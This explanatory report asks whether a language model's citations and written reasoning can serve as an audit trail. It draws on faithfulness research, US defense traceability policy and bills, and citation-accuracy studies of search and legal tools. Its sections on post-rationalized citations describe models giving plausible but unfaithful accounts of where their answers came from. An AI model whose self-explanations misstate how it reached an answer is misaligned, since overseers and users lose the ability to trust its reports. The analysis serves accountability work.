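# Can a language model's citations and stated reasoning serve as an audit trail?

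## What an audit trail must show, and what a model's citation is

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Search assistants, legal research tools and general chatbots run on such models. Many of them attach numbered sources to their answers, and many print reasoning before the answer. Sellers and users often treat these sources and this reasoning as a record that somebody could audit later. Auditors and security engineers call such a record an audit trail, and they have fairly strict criteria for what counts as one. US defense policy uses a related term, "traceable", which concerns whether the responsible people can inspect a system's methods, data sources and documentation.

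### What makes a record usable

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes computer-security guidance for the US government, defines an audit log in its glossary as "a chronological record of system activities". The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets standards for the payment-card industry, adds that a reviewer should be able to reconstruct a transaction from start to final result and be able to verify the trail independently. An audit trail is therefore a record, made as events happen, that lets a later reviewer work out what happened, with what inputs, and which person or system did it.

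A bank ledger is an everyday example of an audit trail. Suppose a customer finds that $400 left her account and says she never sent it. The ledger records the date and time, the two accounts, the amount, the login that ordered the transfer and the balance afterwards. NIST's *Audit Trails*, a chapter of an older security handbook, similarly recommends that an event record specify when the event occurred, the user's ID, the program or command that started it, and the result. With those four items, an investigator who didn't witness the transfer can often tell whether the customer, a clerk or a faulty program moved the money.

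An audit trail entry is valuable partly because of when it is made. The US Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records, *Controls for closed systems* in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), requires drug makers and other regulated companies to keep computer-generated, time-stamped trails that independently record each operator's actions. A note that a clerk writes after a complaint comes in is also evidence, but the clerk writes it knowing what the complaint is about.

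A usable audit trail must also be complete. NIST describes logs that record only successful log-ons, which don't help detect an intruder who is still guessing passwords. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's evidence standard, *AS 1105*, requires auditors of US listed companies to test the accuracy and completeness of the information the company gives them, or to test the controls over it.

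Nobody should be able to alter the record undetected. Under the eCFR rule, a change may not obscure what was previously recorded. Bookkeepers similarly correct a mistaken entry by adding a reversing entry and leaving the original in place. NIST suggests digital signatures or write-once storage, because intruders may edit the log to hide what they did.

The record also cannot rest solely on the word of the party under review. The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company, and warns that questioning company staff does not, on its own, give an auditor enough evidence. A bank's ledger is the bank's own record, but it is credible because the clerk who made the transfer cannot rewrite it and the receiving bank has a matching entry in its own books.

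### How a model produces a cited answer

A model's citation comes out of the same process as the rest of the sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write that process down in a form that simplifies to:

rᵢ ~ p( · | C, Q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

C is the context, the reference text the software gives the model. Q is the question, and the r's are the tokens of the response, each a word or part of a word. To pick token i, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the context, the question and the response so far, and draws one according to those probabilities. It then repeats this for the next token.

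The sources enter through C. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages and the software places them in the model's input before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), using an index of 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia. They called the index non-parametric memory and the model's trained weights parametric memory, which covers what the model can state without reading it in the input. The method appealed partly because people can inspect the index.

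Lewis and colleagues' system draws on both its trained parameters and the passages it retrieves. On one set of real search questions, it answered correctly 11.8 percent of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. It can draw on both sources within a single book title. When it wrote a quiz clue that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*, one retrieved document dominated at the start of the title, but its influence then faded. A comparison model with no retrieval completed the title when given "The Sun".

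*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) describes a citation method that many researchers have since used. The software numbers the retrieved passages (five, in the basic version), puts them in the prompt with an instruction to answer and cite, and adds two worked examples. The model then writes sentences that end in bracketed numbers, because the instruction and examples make those numbers likely. This is output-level attribution, which names a source for a particular statement. The method does not trace where the sentence came from before the number appears.

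van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked at the moment when the number appears. In a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an opening bracket and a full stop compete for the place after the answer. The two researchers ran each question with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which parts of the network tipped the balance. Much of the effect came from parts that register a shallow match, such as the same country name in the question and in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer itself was not among the most decisive drivers. van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run alongside answering as a partly separate process. They studied one model on simple factual questions and did not map how it arrives at the answer, so how far the two processes overlap is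 still unknown.

Some systems deliberately write the answer first and add citations afterwards. In another set-up that Gao and colleagues tested, the model answers without seeing any passages, and a search tool then finds and cites the best-matching passage for each sentence. With ChatGPT as the model, this version recovered 38.3 percent of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4 percent for the ordinary set-up. But the cited passages fully supported only 26.7 percent of its sentences, compared with 73.6 percent. Readers can therefore often detect citations added afterwards because the passages don't support the sentences. When a passage does support its sentence, the reader can't tell that the citation was added later.

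The reasoning that many models write out before a final answer, their *chain of thought*, comes from the same token-by-token process. Once written, it becomes part of the "response so far" and can influence the answer, but that doesn't establish that it did in a given case. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) classes both chains of thought and citations as self-explanations, which are accounts that a model generates of its own output. For an auditor, both are therefore more like an interview with company staff than a ledger.

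### One answer, two histories

Suppose someone asks a RAG system how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and the search component returns three passages:

1. A travel page: the Eiffel Tower stands 324 metres tall, antennas included.
2. An encyclopedia entry: Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower for the World's Fair of 1889.
3. A news story: painters have started on another coat for the tower.

The system answers, "The Eiffel Tower is 324 metres tall [1]."

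The reader sees the same sentence and citation marker whether the model took the figure from passage 1 or from its weights. In the first case, 324 became likely because it was in the context, and the marker followed. If the passage had given 342 metres, the answer would have been 342. In the second case, 324 was already the most likely continuation before the search returned anything, because the height of the Eiffel Tower appears on a great many web pages. The model then attached the marker to the passage with the same number in it, and would still have answered 324 if that passage had given 342.

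Wallat and colleagues, who make this point using the capital of Germany, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is *correct* if the source supports the statement. It is *faithful* if the source also was among the retrieved documents and causally influenced the statement. In the second history the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call such a citation *post-rationalized*, because the model comes up with the answer first and then finds a source that fits it.

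The usual automatic test cannot distinguish the two histories. It is an entailment check, which Gao and colleagues write as a function φ(premise, hypothesis) that returns 1 if the passage implies the statement and 0 if it does not. Its only inputs are the passage and the statement, which are the same in both histories, so both get the same score. A more accurate entailment model would not change that. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) argues that if the model picks its citation after writing the answer, the two agree because the citation was selected to match. Measured rates of this range from 1.2 percent of claims in the smallest model that Abbas and colleagues tested to 57 percent of citations in one of Wallat and colleagues' conditions.

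Two research communities had been using the word "attribution" for different things, which explains part of the confusion. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call them *corroborative* attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, and *contributive* attribution, which finds sources that influenced the model to produce it. If a different model had written the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the corroborative sources would be the same, since support depends only on the sentence and the sources, but the contributive sources could be entirely different. Worledge and colleagues define a contributive source counterfactually, by how the output would change if developers had trained the model without it.

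Their contributive category covers only training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues extend it to passages in the input. They describe a case in which a model misreads a passage and writes something false. A corroborative search finds nothing, because no source supports the statement, but contributive attribution identifies the misread passage, which is the one an investigator would want. In the second Eiffel Tower history, the contributive sources are pages in the training data, and one of them could even be an earlier copy of the travel page.

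In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, and its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. They also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A reader who opens passage 1, finds 324 and concludes that the answer came from there has made a plausible inference, but nothing she looked at shows whether the model took the answer from that passage.

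Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation would be perfectly faithful, and called for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. The tower example gives one reason to agree. If the passage and the weights were each enough to produce 324, removing either leaves the answer unchanged, and there is no clear answer to whether passage 1 caused it. Researchers have still not settled on how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, says they can assess it only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

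### Four questions

A reviewer who holds only that one sentence about the Eiffel Tower has four things to find out, and each takes different evidence.

The support question is whether the source backs the statement. Anyone who can open passage 1 can settle this by reading it, and passage 2 would have failed the test. This is the only one of the four questions that a reader can settle using what the printed answer provides.

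To check use, meaning whether the source shaped the answer, the reviewer needs to rerun the model with the passage altered or removed, or examine the model's internals. A chain of thought containing "according to passage 1" would not be enough, because the model generated those words too.

An audit trail must show a source's origin, or provenance, which is where its information started and what happened to it on the way. An auditor needs this to judge whether the source was sound and current. The travel page was right until March 2022, when a new antenna raised the tower to 330 metres. A citation to it can be correct and faithful even though the answer is out of date. If the model's memory agrees with the page, that isn't independent confirmation, because the training data may be full of pages just as old.

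An audit trail must identify the system that produced an output, including the model, data, version and settings. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented case in which a bank's chatbot steers a customer to a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for her. Months afterwards, the bank's reviewers need to know which version of the model was live in that channel, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, and who had approved the release. The chatbot's answer contains none of this information, and in many companies it is scattered across configuration files and email threads. If a similar record for the tower example showed that the system had searched for passages only after the model had written its answer, the reviewer would know, without any experiment, that passage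 1 had no part in the figure of 324.

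## The Pentagon's traceability principle

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that its AI should be "traceable". The Defense Innovation Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, had proposed the principles in October 2019. In *AI Principles*, a document supporting the proposal, the Board notes that it chose the word "traceable" to match the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which the US had approved in May that year.

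### What the principle asks for

The Board's proposal and the text in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* are close, but the department changed a few phrases:

| | Proposal, October 2019 | Adopted text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What has to meet the standard | the department's "AI engineering discipline" | its "AI capabilities" |
| Who has to understand the AI | "technical experts" | "relevant personnel" |
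| At what stage | none named | when "developed and deployed" |
| What has to be transparent and auditable | methodologies, data sources, design procedure and documentation | the same, almost word for word |

The change from "technical experts" to "relevant personnel" probably matters most to a reviewer. The department could have met the Board's version by employing engineers who understood its systems. The adopted version also covers people in other roles, though it doesn't specify which. The Board mentioned program managers, commanders and operators in its discussion. A commander deciding whether to rely on a target recommendation has little use for training code but needs to know in what conditions the system was tested and where it failed.

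Both versions ask for an "appropriate" understanding, which is no more precise than the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that operators must exercise under the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The Board quotes a US delegation that defended the vagueness of the weapons policy's phrase in 2016, on the grounds that no single standard would fit every weapon. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still describes the phrase as lacking a clear definition.

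The principle is clearer about what people should understand, which is the system and how developers built it. It lists methods, data sources and design documents, but doesn't mention answers, outputs or citations. An image recognizer that prints only "tank, 93 percent" could satisfy it if the right people could inspect the training images, the design and the test results. If nobody in the department knew what data a chatbot's developer had trained it on, the chatbot could fail even if it cited a source for every sentence.

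The Board discussed explanations of particular outputs under the principle of reliability rather than traceability. It said there may be a need for AI that can explain the logic behind a recommendation, and that the level of explanation should depend on the stakes.

This division isn't strict. *Responsible AI* (2022), from the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University, has training slides on the traceability principle that include giving people the rationale for decisions and recommendations. But the slides are mostly about data and documentation. They encourage staff to challenge anyone who describes a system as "unknowable" or "opaque", and to ask what metrics its developers use and who is ultimately responsible for it.

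### The documents that would satisfy it

The Board gives a fairly concrete account of the paperwork it had in mind. During development, it says, the responsible people in the department should receive the design methodology, the relevant design documents and the data sources. For the data it recommends datasheets, which are standard forms that a dataset's creators fill in. A datasheet can record:

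- what the creators assumed about the data and how they collected it
- which population and which period the data cover
- how they cleaned and labeled it
- which uses it suits, which "off label" uses somebody might try, and when to stop using it

The Board also mentions model cards, short summaries of what a model is for and how well it performs. The Software Engineering Institute recommends both forms too.

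Suppose the Army trains a program to recognize vehicles in drone footage, and all of the training footage comes from a desert in summer. The program then mislabels a snow-covered truck. An investigator can't work out why from the label alone, but she can see from the datasheet that the training footage contained no snow. An officer who read the datasheet before deployment could have predicted the problem. Of the four questions, the datasheet covers the one about origin.

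Test records also belong in the audit trail. The Board worried about systems that keep learning after deployment, because nobody can trace all the data they take in. It suggested automatically testing these systems on hypothetical cases throughout their life, to look for bias, brittleness and changes in behavior. It said the stored results can provide a sufficient history of the system's operation. That claim seems too strong, because test results can show that a system began to misbehave between March and April, but they don't record what it did in an actual mission in between.

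The need for version histories comes mostly from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a 2012 policy that the department revised in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the revised directive incorporates the text of the five principles and requires programs to follow the department's responsible-AI plan of June 2022, so traceability became part of the rules for weapons programs. The directive also requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A later version needs fresh approval if it differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, target sets or operating environment. Officials can apply that rule only if they have a record of the approved version. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

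A reviewer with all of these documents could learn a lot about where a system's information came from and which system was running, but she could not reconstruct any particular event. That would take records made during use, which the Board discusses tentatively. It says that logs of who had access to a system "may be increasingly important", and that some systems may also need records of what people used them for. It also raises the idea of after-action reviews, which would depend on data stored during the mission. A small drone has little weight or power to spare for storage, so the Board suggests research on how much to keep. These passages come closer to an audit trail than anything in the principle, but the adopted sentence includes none of them.

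### What has happened to the policy in 2026

The department's January 2026 AI strategy omits ethics language. Arms Control Today also reports that a new policy requires AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that the order implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints.

In mid-August 2026, *DoW Directives*, the Department of War's official list, still showed Directive 3000.09 with a date of January 25, 2023 and no later changes. The principles that the directive incorporates were therefore still in force for weapons, at least on paper, even though the strategy left them out.

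Directive 3000.09's current requirements on auditability may not last long. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered it to review the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The 90 days ran out in early September. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and no new text seems to be public, so what an updated directive would require on auditability is unknown.

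The memorandum gives some idea of what the update has to be consistent with. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", a list that doesn't include "traceable". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward a set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it when necessary. Officials could have both without knowing anything about the training data. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm when a chatbot gives bad advice makes the chatbot more controllable, but it doesn't help an investigator find out where the advice came from.

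Two points in the memorandum help an auditor. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. To enforce that, agencies would need to know which version they have, which is part of the system question. The memorandum also keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting their legal obligations, but an investigator who knows who is accountable still needs evidence of what the software did.

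### Bills that would require records of individual strikes

Several bills in Congress would go further than the principle by requiring records of particular events. The most important is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027, which the committee finished marking up on June 10. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would require autonomous weapons and military AI to keep records of target selection data and logic, and to give human controllers adequate monitoring data. It would also set up a repository for data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

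The draft was still not law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill that the full House had passed with the Senate committee's version. Congress could still change or remove the record-keeping provision.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a separate bill that he introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 8, is more specific about the records. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritize, recommend or engage targets. Each would have to come with records of target selection data, decision logic and the actions of human operators, including the commander accountable for the engagement, in enough detail for a reviewer to check compliance afterwards. This is very nearly the definition of an audit trail. The sections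 on design and safety require anti-tamper mechanisms for the weapon's hardware and software, but not the features that make an audit trail trustworthy, such as time stamps or a copy that the operators can't edit.

Schiff's bill would also keep the older meaning of traceability. Relevant personnel with the necessary clearance would have to be able to audit the weapon's data sources, and the weapon's design and use would have to be consistent with the 2020 principles as they stood on January 1, 2025. Because the bill specifies that date, the department could not loosen the requirement by rewriting the principles.

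Many of the language models that worry lawmakers help planners choose targets for strikes that people then carry out, and are not part of any weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 2, explicitly covers AI that recommends targets or combines intelligence for lethal operations. Before the military could deploy such a system, a senior official would have to determine in writing that it met certain requirements, including documentation of its known limitations, failure modes and assumptions, and enough logging and record retention to support an investigation.

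The House Armed Services Committee wanted to cover the same tools by widening Directive 3000.09. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the department used many such tools to plan strikes in its war with Iran. He argues that ordinary planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise. An AI system may consider the same factors as those people, but he thinks it is almost impossible to understand how the system reaches a decision.

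If Clark is right, the word "logic" in these bills will be hard to apply to neural networks. In an older weapon, the logic might be a rule that an engineer wrote, such as "engage if the object is approaching faster than a set speed and sends no friendly signal". The software can log the speed, the signal and the result of the rule, and a reviewer can replay the decision with those values. A neural network has no such rule to log. Its operators can store the inputs, the output, the model version and what the human did next, but the network computes the output from the inputs using a huge number of learned weights.

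A contractor might fill the gap by storing a language model's written explanation for its recommendation as "decision logic". The record would look complete, but it would be a self-explanation, a term Wallat and colleagues apply to citations and chains of thought. The reviewer would have only the system's own account of why it picked the target, with no independent evidence. Congress could avoid this by defining "logic", or by requiring developers to keep enough of the system's state for a reviewer to rerun the decision with altered inputs.

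### HemingwAI and a different meaning of "traceable"

Some defense contractors already use "traceable" and "auditable" in a different sense, to describe the links between an answer and its sources. A good example is HemingwAI, a program by staff of the contractor ASRC Federal that wraps around any language model and checks its answers against a collection of reference documents. Adams and Banerjee (2026) presented the program in *HemingwAI*, in the proceedings of a Naval Postgraduate School symposium in April, and write that it turns language models into "a reliable and auditable tool".

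The check works roughly as follows:

1. The language model answers the user's question.
2. HemingwAI breaks the answer into small claims, which it stores as triplets (for instance a subject, a relation and an object).
3. It searches the reference documents for passages that bear on each claim.
4. It labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
5. A smaller language model judges whether the whole answer is relevant, complete and free of subjective statements.

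HemingwAI returns the answer with highlights and a confidence score, which is the share of claims that the documents support. In one example, it verified 18 of 22 claims, for a score of 81.8 percent.

ASRC Federal tried this on openly available Army doctrine, in documents of several hundred pages each. An early version named the right document but left users to find the passage. The company's subject experts asked for something quicker, so the developers added links to the exact page, which the paper calls "page-level traceability". The links were useful in a live demonstration, when the language model expanded the abbreviation PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI marked the phrase as a contradiction and took the user to the paragraph with the correct term, Priority Intelligence Requirements.

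Adams and Banerjee also tested the method on HaluBench, a public collection of about 15,000 question-and-answer pairs, each with a reference passage and a label for whether the answer contains a hallucination, meaning a false or invented statement. For a baseline, they had a standalone model, Llama 3.2, judge whether each answer was hallucinated. They then loaded the reference passages into HemingwAI and had it judge the same answers. In random runs of 100 samples, HemingwAI's accuracy was 11 to 21 percent better than the baseline's.

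There are several reasons to be careful with that figure. The paper doesn't specify whether the gain is in percent or percentage points. If the baseline were right 60 percent of the time, an 11 percent gain would bring it to about 67, and an 11-point gain to 71. Runs of 100 are also small. At a true accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error of one run is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points, so chance could account for much of the spread between 11 and 21. The description of the baseline also doesn't mention giving Llama the reference passages. If Llama was judging from memory, part of the gain comes from having the right text rather than from breaking answers into claims. Some improvement is still quite plausible, since checking an answer against a relevant document should beat guessing.

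Even a perfect score on this test would settle only the support question. HaluBench supplies the answers, and HemingwAI retrieves its evidence afterwards, so the evidence can't have influenced them. The order is similar in normal use. HemingwAI has a database that can supply passages to the model before it answers, but the links the user clicks come from a second search based on claims the model has already written. If a model correctly expands PIR, the highlight is green whether the model read the term in a retrieved page or learned it in training. The latter is quite possible, because the doctrine is public and could easily be in the training data.

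HemingwAI's operators can trace the origin of only some of its data. They choose the reference documents, so they know where those came from, but they learn nothing about the data used to train the model. A known source can also be out of date. One of the test questions asked for a comparison of the 2022 and 2025 editions of the Army's field manual on operations, so a claim could match the older edition after the newer one had replaced it.

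HemingwAI users can look up past queries and the results of the checks, which provides part of a log. Adams and Banerjee do not describe storing the model version or settings with each query. They say HemingwAI works with models from several developers, so a reviewer would need that information to know which model answered.

It's fair to call this tool "auditable" if it's clear that users can audit only the answer's claims. But a buyer may read the word in the department's sense. A program manager who sees page-level links on every claim could conclude that the tool satisfies the traceability principle, even though nobody has shown her a datasheet, a design document or a version history.

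### Models that the Pentagon buys

That misunderstanding matters more now that the department buys its most capable models from commercial companies. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies in 2025. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks. Under NSPM-11, agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source models and bring in the most advanced ones from several vendors.

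The Board's advice on datasheets assumes that someone provides the documentation. The Board notes that the department can be a dataset's creator, its user, or both. With a commercial language model, the department is the user of a dataset that it may never see. The supplier chose the training text, filtered it and had people label parts of it, and the supplier has whatever records exist. Without those records, the department cannot document where the model's information came from. Even many correct citations can't replace them, because a citation names a document that supports a sentence, and the model may have learned the sentence from something else.

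Running the model on the department's own computers does not solve this either. The department then controls which version is running, which is valuable, but the model file consists of numbers and contains no list of the documents that shaped them.

Defenders of commercial models can reasonably reply that the department can manage without full provenance if it tests the model thoroughly and makes the supplier report problems. The Board accepted something like this when it proposed probing systems whose data nobody could trace in full. NSPM-11 orders standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security, and Gillibrand's bill would require realistic tests, including adversarial ones where feasible. For many purposes, test results may be better evidence than a datasheet. An officer who wants to know whether a model confuses two types of radar would learn more from 500 test questions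 than from a description of the training text, which for a large language model could be too vague to give an answer.

Supplier reporting would give the department information that tests miss. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Gillibrand would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the department who has access to a model's weights and training, and to report any known sabotage of its data and any evasion of safeguards. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as a theft of the weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

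The reply is incomplete, though. The disclosures Vincent lists are mainly about security and behavior, and they don't include an inventory of training sources, although her list isn't exhaustive. The companies under review would also write the reports themselves, even with a quarterly certificate.

Tests have a different weakness, which is that they can expose an error without showing where it came from. Suppose testers ask a purchased model about medical evacuation rules and it gives a procedure that the Army dropped years ago. They can fix or block that answer. With the supplier's data records, they might discover that the model learned from a superseded manual, and then check its answers on everything else in that manual. Without the records, they have to keep guessing which other questions to ask.

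## Search assistants and legal research tools: does the source support the claim?

Citations are most useful for checking whether a source supports a statement, because a reader can open the source and look. Researchers have measured how often cited sources support the statements attached to them, both in general search assistants and in legal research tools. Law is the more revealing case, because opposing lawyers and judges have reasons to read citations closely, and courts publish what they find.

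### Scoring the citations

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of an answer's statements that are fully supported by their citations. *Citation precision* is the share of its citations that support the statement they are attached to. Researchers need both because a system that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

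A rater judges a sentence by asking whether an ordinary listener would accept it if it began with "according to the cited pages." Liu and colleagues count every statement about the outside world, including obvious ones.

Suppose an assistant answers a question about the Golden Gate Bridge in five sentences, with six citations to pages A to F:

| Sentence | Cited pages | What the pages contain | Sentence supported? | Citations that count |
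|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened to traffic in May 1937. | A, B | A gives the date; B is about the 1906 earthquake | Yes | A |
| It has a 4,200-foot main span and an orange coat of paint. | C, D | C gives only the span; D gives only the color | Yes | C, D |
| Joseph Strauss was its chief engineer. | E | E names him as chief engineer | Yes | E |
| Work began in 1933, and eleven men died during construction. | F | F gives only the starting date | No | none |
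| The bridge connects San Francisco with Marin County. | none | | No | none |

The citations fully support three of the five sentences, so recall is 3/5, or 60 percent. The formula for precision is:

precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

T_fs is the number of citations that fully support their sentence, here A and E. N is the total number of citations. A partly supporting citation counts toward T_ps only if the cited pages together cover the whole sentence and no single page does. C and D qualify, but F doesn't, because no cited page mentions the deaths. Precision is therefore (2 + 2)/6, or about 67 percent.

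All five sentences are true, including the two that fail. The scores measure whether a reader can check an answer, so an answer that accurately copies a mistake from a web page could score 100 percent on both.

Liu and colleagues used 34 human raters, who took about four minutes per answer. To score thousands of answers, researchers usually turn to the entailment check, the automatic test of whether a passage implies a statement. The checker is itself a language model, which its developers trained on pairs of texts that people had labeled according to whether one implied the other. Gao and colleagues, whose method of prompting for citations the first section described, use it roughly like this:

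1. Join all the pages cited for a sentence and ask whether the joined text implies the sentence. The share of sentences that pass is the recall.
2. For each citation on a sentence that passed, ask whether its page implies the sentence alone. If so, the citation counts.
3. If not, take that page away and ask whether the remaining pages still imply the sentence. If they do, the page was unnecessary and its citation doesn't count. If they don't, it does.

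In the bridge answer, page B gets no credit because it doesn't support the claim on its own and page A is enough without it. Page C doesn't support the claim about the span on its own either, but it gets credit because page D isn't enough without it. If the checker makes no mistakes, the software arrives at the same 60 and 67 percent. But the checker does make mistakes, and Gao and colleagues found that it agreed with people better on recall than on precision.

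### Search assistants

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote their own answers. The queries ranged from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam.

| | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 |
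| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 |

YouChat greatly lowers the average recall. The other three average 65 percent, so about a third of their sentences still lacked full support.

The engines whose answers raters found most helpful had the least precise citations, with a correlation of −0.96. A correlation across only four products is weak evidence, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: Bing Chat often copied sentences closely from the pages it cited, which made its citations precise even when the sentences did not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat returned well-cited material about biological evolution.

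These numbers are out of date, because the companies have since replaced the models behind such products several times. The largest recent test of search assistants on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages.

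They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers. In 31 percent, the sourcing had serious problems, which The Sofia Globe's *Study* describes as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution. According to an EBU press release (2025), 20 percent had major accuracy errors. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The BBC's own results had improved somewhat since an earlier round that year.

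Comparing the 31 percent with Liu and colleagues' 74.5 percent precision doesn't show whether citations improved over the intervening two and a half years, because the broadcasters counted answers and Liu and colleagues counted citations. Suppose an assistant gives eight citations per answer and each is sound 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all eight are sound is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent, so about 34 percent of answers would contain at least one bad citation. A sourcing problem in 31 percent of answers is therefore consistent with quite high precision. It is also consistent with low precision, if many bad citations didn't strike the journalists as serious, and we can't tell from the published percentages which is true.

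There doesn't seem to be a newer round. In July 2026 the EBU was still using the October 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), although 10 percent of people in a Reuters Institute survey now used chatbots for news. The assistants have certainly changed since then, so the 2025 rates are probably a poor guide to how current ones perform.

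### Legal research tools

Accurate citation should be easier for legal research tools than for general search assistants, because the legal tools retrieve from curated libraries of cases and statutes. Their customers also pay for reliability. LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate the US market, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool Lexis+ AI.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims with 202 legal queries. The researchers, at Stanford and Yale, wrote or collected the queries and registered them publicly before running them, so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools failed. Eighty queries were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on place or date, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, which covers four states, must accommodate a disability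 that makes commuting hard. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption for the tool to correct.

In spring 2024, the researchers put the queries to Lexis+ AI and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They also tested GPT-4 without a legal database. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. A separate grader who hadn't seen the original labels regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with those labels 85.4 percent of the time.

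Magesh and colleagues grade whether an answer is correct separately from whether its source supports it. They illustrate this with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer of yes that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, is *grounded*. The same answer with no citation is *ungrounded*. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning, it is *misgrounded*, because the case doesn't support the answer even though the answer is correct. They count an answer as hallucinated if it is false or misgrounded, and they count refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete.

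| | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 |

Access to a legal library reduced hallucinations. GPT-4, which had no such access, hallucinated on 43 percent of the queries, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

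Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the last column, mostly because it so often gave no usable answer. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate is about 21 percent for Lexis+ AI, 44 percent for Westlaw and 46 percent for Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more chances to contain an error.

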